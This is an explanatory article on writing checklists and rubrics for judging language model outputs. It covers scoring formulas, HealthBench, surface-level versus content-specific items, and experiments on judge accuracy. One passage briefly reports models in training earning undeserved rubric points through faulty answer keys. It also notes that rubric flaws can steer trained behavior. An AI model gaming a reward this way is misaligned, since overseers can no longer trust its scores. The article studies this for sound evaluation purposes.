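# Designing checklists and rubrics for judging language model responses

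## What a checklist does when a response is judged

Some tasks given to a language model, such as multiple-choice questions and sums, have one correct answer, so a short program can check the response against an answer key. Most requests have no such key, because responses can differ and still be good. Two doctors replying to the same worried patient, for example, will write different messages, and both may be good. Evaluators therefore often write a list of requirements for what a good response should contain or avoid, and have a person or a second model check the response against each one. Such a list is called a checklist or, when its requirements carry points, a rubric.

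Scoring responses by how close they come to one expert answer can penalize good responses that differ from it. *MedRealMM* (2026), a set of test cases from Chinese online medical consultations, rejects this method because several clinically appropriate responses may exist at the same stage of a consultation. It uses the original doctor's reply only as raw material for the first draft of a checklist. ROUGE and BLEU, two long-established automatic measures of closeness, also count the words that a response shares with the reference text, so a correct response in different words can score low, while one that matches the reference except for a wrong digit can score high. *CheckEval* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2024) reports a rank correlation of only 0.17 between one version of ROUGE and human ratings of summaries, where 1 would mean that both put the summaries in the same order.

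### Three ways to judge without a key

A judge is the person or, more often now, the language model that assesses the response. In the simplest arrangement, the judge gives the response one number, often from 1 to 5. This is quick but gives no reasons for the score. *InFoBench* (Qin, Song and colleagues, 2024) compares its own method with a five-point scale on which a 4 means a mostly accurate and comprehensive response that may have slight errors or minor omissions. Someone who sees the 4 cannot tell which error or omission lowered the score. Judges also differ over what the number covers. Lee and colleagues note that many separate features of a text could affect the score for a category as broad as fluency.

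The judge can instead compare two responses and choose the better one. Choosing is often easier than assigning a number, and it suits ranking. But a choice doesn't show whether either response is good, and the number of comparisons grows quickly. Qin and colleagues put it on the order of N² for N systems, and ten systems make 45 pairs. The format also leaves "better" undefined. *Are Checklists Really Useful for Automatic Evaluation of Generative Tasks?* (Furuhashi, Nakayama and colleagues, 2025) names ambiguous criteria as the main limitation of pairwise comparison.

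With a checklist, the judge answers several small questions instead of one large one. One instruction in InFoBench is to write ten one-sentence hotel reviews from ten customers, five positive and five negative, each starting with the word "CUSTOMER" and a number, followed by a two-sentence summary of them all. Qin and colleagues split this into eight yes/no questions, including whether there are exactly ten reviews, whether each is one sentence long, and whether the summary has two sentences. They mark strictly, so if even one review has a second sentence, the answer to the question about review length is "no". A response with one such review, a three-sentence summary, and no other faults gets six "yes" answers out of eight, or 0.75. Readers can check that score by looking at the two questions the response failed.

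### Items, weights and the score

An item, which many papers call a criterion, is one requirement in a list, and the judge marks it as met or not met. Some items name only a quality, such as correctness, and others name the content that would show it. An item's weight is the number of points it adds to the total when the response meets it. A penalty is an item with a negative weight, and a response meets it by doing the bad thing it describes. A checklist is a set of yes/no items, usually with equal weights. A rubric is a set of items with points, and some of the items may be penalties, although many recent papers call plain checklists rubrics too.

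Most rubric systems, as *ExecRubrics* (2026) observes, amount to a weighted sum of such items. To turn the sum into a score, the evaluator divides it by the most points that a response could earn:

$$\text{score} = \frac{\sum_j w_j z_j}{\sum_{j:\,w_j>0} w_j}$$

Here $w_j$ is the weight of item $j$, and $z_j$ is 1 if the response meets the item and 0 otherwise. Penalties count in the numerator but not in the denominator, so a response that meets every positive item and incurs no penalty scores 1.

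Suppose a user asks what to do about a small kitchen burn, and the evaluator has written three positive items and one penalty. A response tells the user in plain words to hold the burn under cool running water. It leaves out when to see a doctor, and it recommends butter.

| Item | Weight | Met? | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tells the user to cool the burn under running water | 5 | yes | 5 |
| Explains when to see a doctor | 3 | no | 0 |
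| Uses plain words | 1 | yes | 1 |
| Recommends putting butter on the burn | −4 | yes | −4 |

The points add up to 2 and the positive weights to 9, so the score is 2/9, or 0.22. Without the butter, the same response would score 6/9, or 0.67. A response that suggested the butter and earned no positive points would score −4/9. The weights also reflect somebody's medical judgment that suggesting the butter (4 points) is somewhat worse than failing to mention the doctor (3 points), and the score depends on that judgment as much as on the response.

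If every weight is 1 and there are no penalties, the formula gives the share of items met. Lee and colleagues score this way, so 15 "yes" answers to 20 questions give 0.75.

To score a whole dataset, Qin and colleagues pool the items of all instructions and divide the number met by the total, which gives longer lists more influence. The alternative is to compute a score for each instruction and average the scores. If a model meets all three items of one list and four of the eight items of another, pooling gives 7/11, or 0.64, and averaging gives 0.75.

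### From the classroom to language models

*From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026), a survey of rubrics for language models, traces the rubric to educational measurement, where it turns a teacher's unspoken sense of quality into criteria that other people can apply. A holistic rubric gives a single overall judgment, such as one grade for an essay, while an analytic rubric gives separate marks for dimensions such as argument, organization and grammar. Early evaluation of language models used both. In 2023, the benchmark MT-Bench had a model judge whole responses, and the method G-Eval had one score text dimension by dimension. The survey adds a more detailed kind, the atomic rubric, in which each criterion is a statement that is either true or false of the response. The checklists of 2024 are atomic rubrics.

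InFoBench appeared in January of that year with 500 instructions and 2,250 yes/no questions. A subject expert wrote each instruction along with its questions, and a second expert checked them. These lists are input-specific, meaning that each applies to only one input. To test the method, three specialists in language processing rated the responses of five models to 50 of the instructions, first on the five-point scale and then with the questions. Qin and colleagues then measured how much the three agreed on which of two models had done better. On a measure where 0 is chance and 1 is complete agreement, they reached 0.28 with the scale and 0.53 with the questions. The specialists always used the questions second, so some of the gain may come from already knowing the responses.

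CheckEval followed in March with generic lists, meaning that one list serves every input in a dataset. It took the dimensions that earlier researchers had used to rate summaries and conversations, and broke each into questions that leave the judge less room for interpretation. For instance, the judge decides whether all the words in a sentence are spelled correctly, rather than how grammatical the sentence is.

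TICK, also from 2024, has a model write the checklist. According to *Checklist Engineering Empowers Multilingual LLM Judges* (2025), TICK generates the checklist from the instruction, and models then use it to improve their own responses. Furuhashi and colleagues report that TICK's prompt limits each checklist to between two and eight items.

For *WildBench*, Lin, Deng and colleagues (2024) collected 1,024 difficult requests from real conversations with chatbots and gave each a list of five to ten questions, which two models drafted and people reviewed. One user wanted a beautiful and poetic essay of more than 1,200 words on the G20 summit, with plenty of data and some references to ancient Indian history, and the list has a question for each of these requirements. The judge uses the list as guidance and does not add up the answers. It describes the strengths and weaknesses of the response,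 then gives a score from 1 to 10. In a second version of the test, it compares two responses and calls one much better, slightly better, or neither better. Similarly, the judge used by Furuhashi and colleagues marks every item and then gives its own verdict. Because the weights are not fixed in advance, as they are in a summed score, the judge decides how much each item counts, and two judges that agree on every item can still give different scores.

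Checklists have since come to be used in training as well as evaluation. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (Shan and Shao, 2026) describes methods that use a weighted sum of item scores as the reward, the number that training pushes a model to increase. A flaw in a checklist can then affect the model's behavior as well as distort its scores. For example, if a checklist gives points for any mention of a doctor, training on it will favor responses that mention doctors whether or not the user needs one.

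### HealthBench and HealthBench Professional

The best-known lists by experts are in medicine. OpenAI released HealthBench in May 2025, with 5,000 realistic health conversations and a list for each. The model under test replies to the user's last message. HTN's *OpenAI introduces HealthBench benchmark for evaluating capabilities of health AI systems* (2025) reported that the items cover such matters as facts the reply must include and jargon it should avoid. *Safety-Preserving Medical LLM Fine-Tuning via Bilevel Data Selection* (2026) reports that 262 physicians developed 48,562 different items. Each item has a nonzero weight between −10 and +10. A judge model takes one item at a time and returns "true" or "false" with a brief reason.

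Most of HealthBench's items apply to a single conversation, but 34 of them, the consensus criteria, recur across many. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) applied HealthBench's lists to 3,474 of the AI summaries that Google shows above its search results. Of the 41,180 items it used, about 85% were specific to one conversation, and about 30% described content to avoid. The lists had a median of 12 items and ranged from 2 to 48. Each item also has a label for the quality it concerns: accuracy, completeness, context awareness, communication or instruction following.

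One case shows how the points work. Ravichandran, Kumar and colleagues (2025), in *OpenAI's HealthBench in Action*, tested their own company's medical assistant on a question from a clinician whose patient, a hemophiliac, was bleeding into a joint and losing blood pressure despite treatment. The list had four items:

- The reply tells the user, within the first one or two sentences, to call for emergency help (+10).
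- It fails to direct the user to emergency help (−10).
- It mentions fluid resuscitation (+7).
- It recommends replacement of the missing clotting factor and gives specific doses (+8).

The assistant recommended fluids and discussed the clotting factor without giving a dose, but it never told the clinician to call anyone. It earned 7 points and lost 10, scoring −3/25, or −0.12. If it had opened by telling the clinician to call for help, it would have scored 17/25, or 0.68. Giving that advice later in the response would have avoided the penalty without earning the reward, for a score of 7/25, or 0.28. The physicians who wrote this list evidently wanted the omission to outweigh everything else, and they did this by covering nearly the same behavior with two items.

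Accounts differ on what happens to a score below zero. Ravichandran and colleagues raise it to zero for each response. *Safety-Preserving Medical LLM Fine-Tuning via Bilevel Data Selection*, which sets out to follow the official protocol, keeps negative scores and applies a floor of zero only to the average over all conversations. The choice can change results considerably. If a model scores 1 on one conversation and −0.44 on another, its average is 0.28 under the official rule and 0.50 under Ravichandran and colleagues' rule, which gives a harmful reply the same score as a worthless one.

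HealthBench Professional, which OpenAI released in 2026, covers clinicians' work in consultations, writing and documentation, and medical research. Physicians wrote both the conversations and the items. Cruz and Rey-Blanco (2026), in *MDIA*, report that OpenAI selected its 525 cases from 15,079 conversations. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks*, about a third of the cases come from doctors who were deliberately looking for weaknesses in the models, and the hardest conversations appear 3.5 times as often as they otherwise would. The scoring formula is the same as before, except that it also adjusts for response length. *InclusionMed* (2026) applies this adjustment because length can influence automated judges.

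The new lists are much shorter. Dixit and Hosseini (2026), in *Are We Grading Properly?*, count 1,135 items, barely more than two per conversation. Each verdict therefore affects the score more. If a list has two positive items of equal weight, one mistake by the judge changes the conversation's score by 0.50, compared with 0.08 if it has twelve.

On this benchmark, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 scored 48.1 out of 100, and 59.0 inside the company's product for clinicians. Replies by physicians, who had internet access and unlimited time, scored 43.7. OpenAI built the test and ran its own models on it, as The Decoder points out. The physicians' score means that their replies, on a set of cases chosen for difficulty, earned less than half of the points that other physicians had attached to an ideal reply, not that more than half of what they wrote was wrong. Doctors also do not normally answer medical questions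 in the style of a chatbot, a limitation that OpenAI acknowledged when it made the same comparison on the first HealthBench, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark*.

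## Surface-level and content-specific items

Items differ in how much information they give the judge. To check an answer about the height of Mount Everest, one evaluator might write "Is the answer correct?" and another "Does the response state that Everest is 8,849 m high?" The judge has to know the height already to answer the first question, but only has to read the response to answer the second.

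Furuhashi and colleagues distinguish surface-level items from content-specific ones. They credit the distinction to previous studies without naming any, and they give an example of each kind instead of a definition. Their examples fit these definitions: a surface-level item names a quality, such as correctness, without saying what content would show it, and a content-specific item states content that a response should or should not contain.

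The rubric for the kitchen burn had both kinds. "Uses plain words" is surface-level, because the judge decides which words are plain. "Recommends putting butter on the burn" is content-specific, even though it is a penalty. "Explains when to see a doctor" is in between, because it gives the topic but not the signs that someone should see a doctor, such as large blisters.

### Distinctions that look similar

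An item is surface-level if it doesn't state specifically what the judge should find, whether it concerns form or substance. "Is the answer correct?" and "Is the formatting appropriate?" are both surface-level. But an item about form can also be specific. In the hotel task from InFoBench, one item is whether each review starts with "CUSTOMER" and a number, which leaves the judge nothing to decide. Liu and Wang (2026), in *Rubrics from the Task, Verdicts from Evidence*, give another example, a requirement that the letter "p" appear at least 15 times. The judge has to count, but needs no taste or knowledge of the subject.

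Whether an item is surface-level or content-specific also doesn't depend on whether the user asked for what it checks. One task used by Furuhashi and colleagues is to rewrite an email requesting a day off to make it more professional. An item on whether the new email keeps a professional tone checks a stated requirement and is surface-level. Another item checks that the email still contains the request and the date. The user never said to keep the date, so this requirement is implied, but the item is content-specific because it mentions the request and the date. A third item checks whether the subject line is appropriate. This requirement is also implied, but the item is surface-level.

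The distinction between surface-level and content-specific items is most easily confused with the one between generic and input-specific lists. *When Rubrics Fail* (2026), a study of errors that medical rubrics miss, applies the latter distinction to single items as well. An item written for one question may contain none of the answer. Furuhashi and colleagues' models wrote two items for the task of finding the derivative of 2x² + 5x, and only one gives the result. The table lists these two with the Everest question and an invented item for a dataset of medical emergencies in Japan, where the ambulance number is 119.

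| Item | Written for one input? | Kind | What the judge must supply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the answer correct? | no | surface-level | the answer to every question |
| Does it apply the power rule correctly to 2x²? | yes | surface-level | the rule, and the result 4x |
| Does it simplify the derivative of 2x² + 5x to 4x + 5? | yes | content-specific | the ability to see that 5 + 4x is the same |
| Does it tell the user to call 119? | no | content-specific | nothing beyond reading |

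Suppose a response gives 2x as the derivative of 2x² and therefore answers 2x + 5. A judge using the power-rule item has to do the calculation itself to find the mistake, while a judge using the item that states the correct answer only has to compare 2x + 5 with 4x + 5.

The power-rule item would also fail a correct response in which the student reaches 4x + 5 from the definition of the derivative as a limit, without using the power rule. *Rubricon* (2026), a system that generates and refines rubrics, tries to prevent such items by instructing the model that writes them not to require a step that matters only to someone following one particular derivation.

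### Where the judge's knowledge comes from

To decide whether a response is correct, a judge needs to know what a correct response contains. The writer of a content-specific item puts that knowledge in the list. If an item is surface-level, the judge has to get it from its own training or from material supplied with the list.

*Chasing the Tail* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) has a model write rubrics for use in training, and the instructions to that model include the items "Mentions the capital of Canada" and "Mentions that the capital of Canada is Ottawa." Only the second item includes the answer, so a judge using the first has to recall it. If a response says that the capital is Toronto, a judge that takes the first item literally may even mark it as met, because the response does mention a capital. The instructions also give "the response must be accurate" as an example of a vague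 item.

Some evaluators deliberately rely on the judge's memory. A judge prompt in *AJ-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for judges, has the model decide whether a claim is factually correct "according to your knowledge". In a second version, the claim must also meet the requirements of a rubric, so a claim that matches the rubric can still fail if the judge believes it is false.

A broad medical item can require the judge to know a great deal. *Evaluating Rubric Generation with Interventional Transfer* (Skalnes, Price and colleagues, 2026) contrasts an item that requires "all relevant clinical facts" with one that requires guidance on the dose of acetaminophen (paracetamol) for a user who weighs 50 kg. The paper points out that a judge would have to know all the clinical facts to apply the first item. The second names the drug and the weight but doesn't give a dose, so a judge that reads it literally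 would accept any dosing guidance, including a dangerous dose. The paper therefore goes too far in saying that this item specifies exactly what to do.

The writer still has to add the number. If the writer's guideline allows 15 mg per kilogram in a single dose, the limit for this 50 kg user is 15 × 50 = 750 mg, and the item can read "Gives a single dose of no more than 750 mg". The judge then doesn't need to know any pharmacology. But if the writer types 7,500 by mistake, a judge that follows the list will give points to a response that recommends an overdose.

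The gain depends on who writes the list. A physician can add knowledge the judge lacks. If the same model writes the list and judges the responses, naming the answer adds no knowledge unless the model looks something up or reasons longer while writing. But naming the answer still settles it before the judge reads any response, so the judge holds every response to the same standard and a confident wrong one is less likely to persuade it.

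Liu and Wang chose the opposite design. They train a model with 4 billion parameters, small by current standards, to write rubrics from the instruction alone. Its prompt forbids putting the correct answer into an item unless the task supplies it. They want each item to follow from the task and to allow for good responses that differ in substance. The rule also keeps the small model's factual mistakes out of the list. But the judge is just as small. It can run programs to count words or letters, but it has to assess the meaning of a response by its own reasoning, so factual mistakes can still affect its verdict.

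Evaluators can also give the judge a document to check against. Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, describe a system that retrieved three passages about the cost of adding a second floor to a house, then answered that the passages did not allow an estimate. A judge that saw only this answer found nothing wrong with it in three separate runs. When the same judge also saw the passages, it pointed out that one of them gave a range of $100 to $300 per square foot.

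Giving judges the source made a large difference on a collection of texts in which people had labeled each claim as supported by its source or not. On a measure where 0.5 is chance, the best of three judges scored 0.587 without the source, and the worst scored 0.775 with it. Using the most expensive judge, which cost 10 to 17 times as much as the cheapest, did not make up for leaving out the source. A surface-level item such as "Is every claim supported?" is therefore much easier to answer with the source at hand.

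Surface-level items often leave out the standard to grade against, as well as facts. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) reports that two human raters placed an English learner's essay at level 2 for grammar, on a scale from 1 to 5, while all five automated judges placed it at level 1. The judges had descriptions of the levels but did not know how other learners wrote, and the raters may have been grading against that group. The judges may also have been too severe about small errors, and the data cannot separate the two explanations. In another case, a response said that LED televisions use light-emitting diodes to create images, and one judge objected that they are really LCD televisions with LED backlighting. The objection is accurate, but a question about factuality does not specify whether such a simplification should count as an error.

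### When the list is wrong

Experts make mistakes when they write items, though it is hard to say how many. For *PRBench* (2025), a benchmark of legal and financial questions, experts had to write items that were correct and free of misconceptions. A second expert then reviewed each item, and agreed with 93.9% of them. Some of the disputed items may have been unclear rather than false, and the second expert may have missed errors in the others.

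Items can also be true and still check for the wrong thing. One task in Furuhashi and colleagues' data is to identify the programming language of a short piece of code. The generated list has an item on whether the response recognizes the "printf" function as characteristic of C. The item gives away the right answer, but it also requires a reason that the user did not ask for, so a response that says only "C" fails the item despite being correct.

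*Recursive Reward Improvement via Adversarial Meta-Prompt Evolution* (2026) sorts cases from training in which a model earned points it did not deserve. In 14% of them, the cause was a "faulty answer key", meaning an item that was wrong, out of date, or tied to one of several defensible choices. The share was 9% in runs based on HealthBench Professional and 32% in runs based on ProfBench. These are shares of scoring failures, so they do not show how many items were faulty.

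Content that is correct in one country can be wrong in another. Hisada, Orimo and colleagues (2026) adapted 79 HealthBench conversations for Japan in *JHealthBench-L* and had to change emergency numbers, blood-pressure categories and recommended drugs. For one cough syrup, replacing the drug's name was not enough. The Japanese product has different ingredients, so the rubric item would have penalized an accurate statement about them.

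Hisada and colleagues scored 18 models with both the adapted lists and a plain machine translation. For items whose text differed, the verdict changed 17.7% of the time, compared with 7.3% when the judge repeated the same grading. Many of the edits changed only the wording, so the 17.7% does not measure only the effect of foreign medical facts. An item such as "Gives the correct emergency number" would have needed no editing, but the judge would have had to supply the Japanese number itself.

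Surface-level items also drew criticism in this work. Hisada and colleagues quote one, "The response has no factually incorrect information", that a reviewer considered impossible to judge.

A judge may also ignore the content of the list. Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Judging Against the Reference* using reference answers, which play the same role as the content in an item. They took questions with known answers and replaced each answer with a false one of the same type. In one example, they replaced the goalkeeper Gianluigi Buffon with Joyce John II, who has no connection with football. They told the 13 judges to mark a response as correct if it matched the reference, regardless of their own beliefs.

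On a set of science questions, GPT-4o followed true references 98.5% of the time and false ones 49.8% of the time, about the same as guessing. GPT-5's rate barely changed, from 97.6% to 95.3%. Telling GPT-4o more firmly to follow the reference helped only partly. The gap almost disappeared when the true reference was replaced with the answer the judge itself would have given, so the judges could follow the procedure but failed when the reference conflicted with their own answers.

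The experiment shows that naming content does not guarantee that the judge will use it. However, replacing answers at random produces stranger references than a careful writer would, and newer models may be less prone to the problem, as GPT-5 was. When the list contains a mistake, a judge that overrules it may reach the right verdict. But whenever the judge overrules an item, the score no longer depends on the list alone, and readers can't tell from the score which items the judge overruled.

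Dixit and Hosseini use RIFT, a classification of rubric faults that includes the typical failures of both kinds of item. An "ungrounded" item requires the judge to verify a factual claim but provides no facts, sources, time period or method of checking. A "misaligned or rigid" item checks the wrong thing, contains a false assumption, or requires something narrower than the user asked for. By majority vote, five judge models classified 20.6% of HealthBench Professional's items as ungrounded and 55.9% as misaligned or rigid. These percentages are rough at best, because the judges agreed poorly on which items had which fault.

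### Hard cases

A writer can safely name specific content in an item if every good response must contain or avoid that content and the writer knows what it is. The requests for the height of Everest and the derivative meet both conditions, but many others do not.

If a user asks for a fourteen-line poem about autumn, an item can check the number of lines. But the item "Mentions falling leaves" would fail a good poem about the first frost. Poems can be vivid without sharing any content, so a surface-level item is better for judging vividness than a content-specific one. Liu and Wang separate strict rules, which a response meets or fails, from principles, which the judge scores from 0 to 100. They use vividness of language as their example of a subjective quality. Such a score gives up the yes/no format, but it suits a quality that comes in degrees.

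If a user asks a contested question, such as whether cities should ban cars from their centers, an item that requires support for a ban would fail a careful argument against one. The item's writer can still require the response to get specific facts right and to address the strongest objection to its own position. The judge then has to decide which objection is strongest, which is a smaller decision than whether the opinion is correct. If the user instead asks for a speech in favor of the ban, the item can require that position because it is part of the task.

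Facts in checklist items can go out of date. Even the standard example, Everest's height, has changed. Reference works commonly gave it as 8,848 m until China and Nepal announced a new figure of 8,848.86 m in December 2020, so an item from 2019 would fail a response that gives the current rounded figure of 8,849 m. For something that changes more often, such as the head of a company, the judge's training may also be out of date. Lee and colleagues found that judges more often accepted a replaced reference on fast-changing topics, possibly because they were less confident about them. A judge is therefore most likely to follow the checklist on the topics where its items go out of date soonest. The writer can date the item and review it regularly, or leave the fact out and let the judge search for it.

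A checklist item should not name one right answer when the question has many. Kumar and colleagues found a similar problem with news summaries, since one article can have many acceptable summaries. Giving the judge the article raised its precision, the share of its complaints that pointed to real errors, but adding a correct reference summary removed 82% of that gain. A reference did help on questions with a single answer. Although a reference summary is not a checklist, a checklist copied from one good response could well penalize acceptable differences in the same way.

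### Items in between

A writer can narrow the judge's decision without giving the answer by making an item more specific than the name of a quality. The acetaminophen item does this by including the topic and the user's weight. Other items specify a category, a number of examples, or a visible sign of the quality.

*Two-Level Meta-Rubrics for Evaluating Open-Ended Generation* (Chen, Feizollahi et al., 2026) gives the example of a dish that cooks make with various red meats. A good answer doesn't have to name any particular meat, but it should convey that the dish nearly always uses some red meat, and a rubric writer can make that an item. The paper also allows items that accept any few entries from a longer list.

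The table gives versions of four items at each level. The examples for working from home are from Furuhashi and colleagues, except the one in the last column.

| Request | Surface-level | In between | Content-specific |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acetaminophen dose at 50 kg | Is the medical advice correct? | Does it give guidance on the dose for 50 kg? | Does it give a single dose of no more than 750 mg? |
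| Ingredients of the red-meat dish | Is the description accurate? | Does it say that the dish uses some kind of red meat? | Does it say that the dish uses lamb? |
| Being productive at home | Are the suggestions actionable and clear? | Is there guidance on setting goals or prioritizing tasks? | Does it recommend writing three goals each morning? |
| A poem about autumn | Is the language vivid? | Does it describe a sound or a smell? | Does it describe the smell of wet leaves? |

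The content-specific version is the best of the three only in the first row. In the other rows, it would fail good responses that made a different choice. A response can also pass the version in between without having the quality that version stands for. For example, a dull poem can describe a smell, and a useless list of tips can mention goals.

One way to find such items is to split a broader one. In *Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling*, Shen, Qiu and colleagues (2026) collect eight sample responses to a request and have a model break up any item that more than two of them meet. They reason that an item most responses pass is little help in deciding which is better. On one benchmark, the average list grew from 7.4 items to about 20. Splitting makes each item narrower, but it does not necessarily give the judge the knowledge needed to apply it. If "Is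 the medical advice correct?" becomes "Is the dose correct?" and "Are the warnings correct?", the judge still has to know the correct dose.

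## Experiments on whether specific items improve judgment

Two studies measured how much content-specific items help a judge. Furuhashi and colleagues had a model write lists in six ways and found that none was best for every judge. *When Rubrics Fail* compares three levels of specificity on medical questions and reports a large benefit from the most specific lists, but the system that wrote them had access to the evidence behind the correct answers.

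### Six ways of writing a list

Furuhashi and colleagues used GPT-4o to write all their checklists, 22,985 items in total. In their baseline prompt, they asked for yes/no questions that cover everything clearly relevant to the input and avoid vague wording. A second prompt, "Specify", adds only the requirement that the questions take into account possible answers to the input. For the derivative of 2x² + 5x, the baseline prompt produced an item about applying the power rule, and Specify produced one that includes the answer, 4x + 5.

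Two more methods keep the baseline wording, but one asks for half as many items and the other for one and a half times as many. In "Self-refine", GPT-4o rates each baseline item from 1 to 5, comments on it and rewrites the list. The sixth method uses the prompt from TICK without its examples, which the paper does not print. Specify hardly changed the length of the lists, which averaged 5.1 items on the larger dataset, compared with 4.6 for the baseline.

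The eight judges were GPT-4o and seven open models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. In the first of two tasks, they chose the better response in each of 885 pairs from LLMBar, a collection in which people had already marked the better one. Some LLMBar pairs are adversarial, meaning their makers designed the worse response to look attractive to a judge. In the second, they rated 250 responses from InFoBench on its five-point scale, and Furuhashi and colleagues compared these ratings with the rounded average of three experts' ratings.

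Each judge did every evaluation ten times. For pairs of responses, the researchers swapped the order half the time, took the majority verdict and counted a 5–5 split as half right. For ratings, they averaged the ten numbers and measured agreement with the experts using Krippendorff's alpha, where 0 means chance-level agreement and 1 means perfect agreement.

A judge with a list marked each item "yes", "no" or "n/a", while a judge without one wrote down its reasons before giving a verdict. The experiment therefore compares lists with free reasoning, which is a harder test for lists than a comparison with a verdict given without reasons.

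### No method won everywhere

The table shows which method brought each judge closest to the human labels and which left it furthest away. "None" means judging without a list, and "short" and "long" are the baseline lists with fewer or more items.

| Judge | Pairs: best | Pairs: worst | Ratings: best | Ratings: worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Specify | Self-refine | Specify | Baseline |
| Qwen2.5 32B | Short and long | None | Long | Baseline |
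| Gemma 2 27B | Specify | None | Long | Long |
| Mistral Small 24B | TICK | None | Self-refine | Long |
| Gemma 2 9B | Self-refine | None | Short | Specify |
| Ministral 8B | TICK | None | Self-refine | Baseline |
| Llama 3.1 8B | TICK | None | Specify | Baseline |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Self-refine | Short | Self-refine | TICK |

One entry must be a misprint, because long lists can't be both best and worst for Gemma 2 27B.

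Specify came first in four of the sixteen comparisons and Self-refine in five. If the seven settings differed only by luck, each would win about two or three, so four wins are weak evidence for Specify. Comparing Specify with the baseline is more informative because the two prompts differ by a single requirement. The Specify lists did best and the baseline lists did worst when GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 8B rated responses, but the Specify lists did worst when Gemma 2 9B rated them.

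The clearest pattern is in pairwise comparison, where six of the eight judges did worst without a checklist. Having a checklist mattered more in that task than how GPT-4o wrote it. But the small models gained little, and Furuhashi and colleagues suggest that judges may already consider much of what the items cover. *AutoChecklist* (2026), which describes a toolkit for generating checklists, cites the study as finding that checklists are not consistently useful. This summarizes the ratings fairly but understates the pairwise result.

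### Using a list only when the judge wavers

Furuhashi and colleagues also tested whether a judge needs a checklist every time. They guessed that a checklist would help most when the judge's own verdicts were inconsistent. For pairs, they measured inconsistency by the number of votes for the less popular response. If a judge preferred the first response seven times out of ten, the value was 3. They used the checklist only when this value reached a threshold, varied from 1 to 5. For ratings, they applied a threshold to the standard deviation of the ten scores.

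With eight judges and six methods, there were 48 cases for each task. On pairs, selective use made a statistically significant difference in 20 cases: all six methods for GPT-4o and for Gemma 2 9B, five for Qwen2.5 7B and three for Qwen2.5 32B. The other four judges showed no significant difference with any method. On ratings, none of the 48 cases was significant. At this significance level, two or three cases in 48 would be expected by chance, so the result for pairs is unlikely to be luck. The lack of significant results for ratings is harder to interpret, because a test on only 250 responses could easily miss a modest gain.

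Using a checklist selectively can work better than always using one, because a checklist sometimes changes a rating that was already right. On the task of naming a programming language, for example, Qwen2.5 7B matched the experts' rating of 5 without a checklist but moved away from it when given the one with the item about "printf". A checklist can also correct a rating. Ministral 8B gave 3 to a set of paraphrases that the experts had rated 5, but came closer to their rating when given items about whether the response offered alternatives that fit the sentence.

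The method saves little money because it needs several verdicts without a list to determine whether to use one. It also never helps when a judge is consistently wrong. If an adversarial response gets the same wrong verdict ten times out of ten, the inconsistency value is 0 and the list isn't used.

### Removing one item at a time

To find out which items help, Furuhashi and colleagues first looked for lists that made a large difference to a judgment. They used one judge, Qwen2.5 7B, and computed

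$$\Delta_{\text{all}} = |s_{\text{gold}} - s_{\text{none}}| - |s_{\text{gold}} - s_{\text{all}}|$$

Here $s_{\text{gold}}$ is the average human score, and $s_{\text{none}}$ and $s_{\text{all}}$ are the judge's average scores without and with the list. A positive value means that the list brought the judge closer to the humans. They kept lists that moved the judge by at least 0.3 on pairs or 1.5 on ratings, in either direction. Then they removed one item at a time and computed

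$$\Delta_{\text{abl}} = |s_{\text{gold}} - s_{\text{all}}| - |s_{\text{gold}} - s_{\text{abl}}|$$

where $s_{\text{abl}}$ is the judge's average score with the shortened list. Here a positive value counts against the item, because the judge came closer to the humans without it.

Suppose the experts' average for a recommendation letter is 4.7, and the judge's average is 4.5 without a list and 2.8 with one. Then $\Delta_{\text{all}}$ is 0.2 − 1.9 = −1.7, and the list counts as harmful. If removing an item about the letter's length raises the judge's average to 3.6, $\Delta_{\text{abl}}$ is 1.9 − 1.1 = 0.8, and that item counts as harmful too.

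| | LLMBar | InFoBench |
|---|---|---|
| Helpful items in helpful lists | 1,079 of 2,018 (53.5%) | 56 of 56 (100%) |
| Harmful items in harmful lists | 3,847 of 9,157 (42.0%) | 599 of 1,472 (40.7%) |

These numbers overstate how harmful the items are. On LLMBar, removing an item usually changed the average by less than 0.1, and one changed verdict in ten is enough to move it by 0.1. Many items were therefore labeled based on a difference that could disappear if the judge ran again. Only 102 of the 3,847 items labeled harmful on LLMBar had an effect above 0.9.

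An item's label also depends on the list it appears in. In the task of making an email more professional, the question of whether the email "maintains a professional tone throughout" counted as helpful in the baseline list, harmful in the TICK list and neither in the Specify list.

Overlapping items can also look irrelevant when they are removed one at a time. If a letter is far too long and two items concern its length, removing either one may change nothing, because the other still lowers the score. In *Rubrics Carry the Standard*, Asgari, Ying and colleagues (2026) avoid this problem for lists where a response passes only if it meets every item. They divide each failure equally among the unmet items, so if the letter fails two items, each gets half. This equals the Shapley value, a standard way in game theory to divide a joint result among its contributors. The equal division holds only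 for lists that a response must meet in full, so it would not carry over directly to judges that give their own overall verdict.

### Poor items or inconsistent scores

Furuhashi and colleagues then read the items with the largest effects. Of 204 harmful items, they considered 177 (87%) reasonable to ask about the response. Most of the rest covered too little of what made a response good.

They also compared the generated items for InFoBench with the ones that experts had written for the same tasks. One generated item, on whether a letter has approximately 250 words, was nearly the same as an expert's. Harmful items, which pulled the judge away from the human ratings, were more likely than helpful ones to match an expert's item. Experts had written a match for 75 of the 102 most harmful items (74%) but only 29 of the 56 helpful ones (52%).

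One reading is that the items are poor, including some that the experts wrote. The other, which Furuhashi and colleagues favor, is that the human ratings are inconsistent, so a sound item can disagree with them. InFoBench gives some support to the second reading, since Furuhashi and colleagues cite a correlation among its experts of only 0.353 on the easier tasks and 0.519 on the harder ones. Qin and colleagues concede that some of the easier tasks contain subjective requirements. One asks for a questionnaire that is "helpful" to hotel guests, and people find it hard to agree on what that means.

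But inconsistent ratings can't explain the results on LLMBar as easily. *Evaluating Large Language Models at Evaluating Instruction Following* (2023), which introduced LLMBar, reports that pairs of experts agreed on 94% of 80 sampled cases. Yet the share of harmful items on LLMBar was about the same as on InFoBench. Some of the 885 pairs do come from older collections with weaker agreement, such as MT-Bench (63%), so label quality varies.

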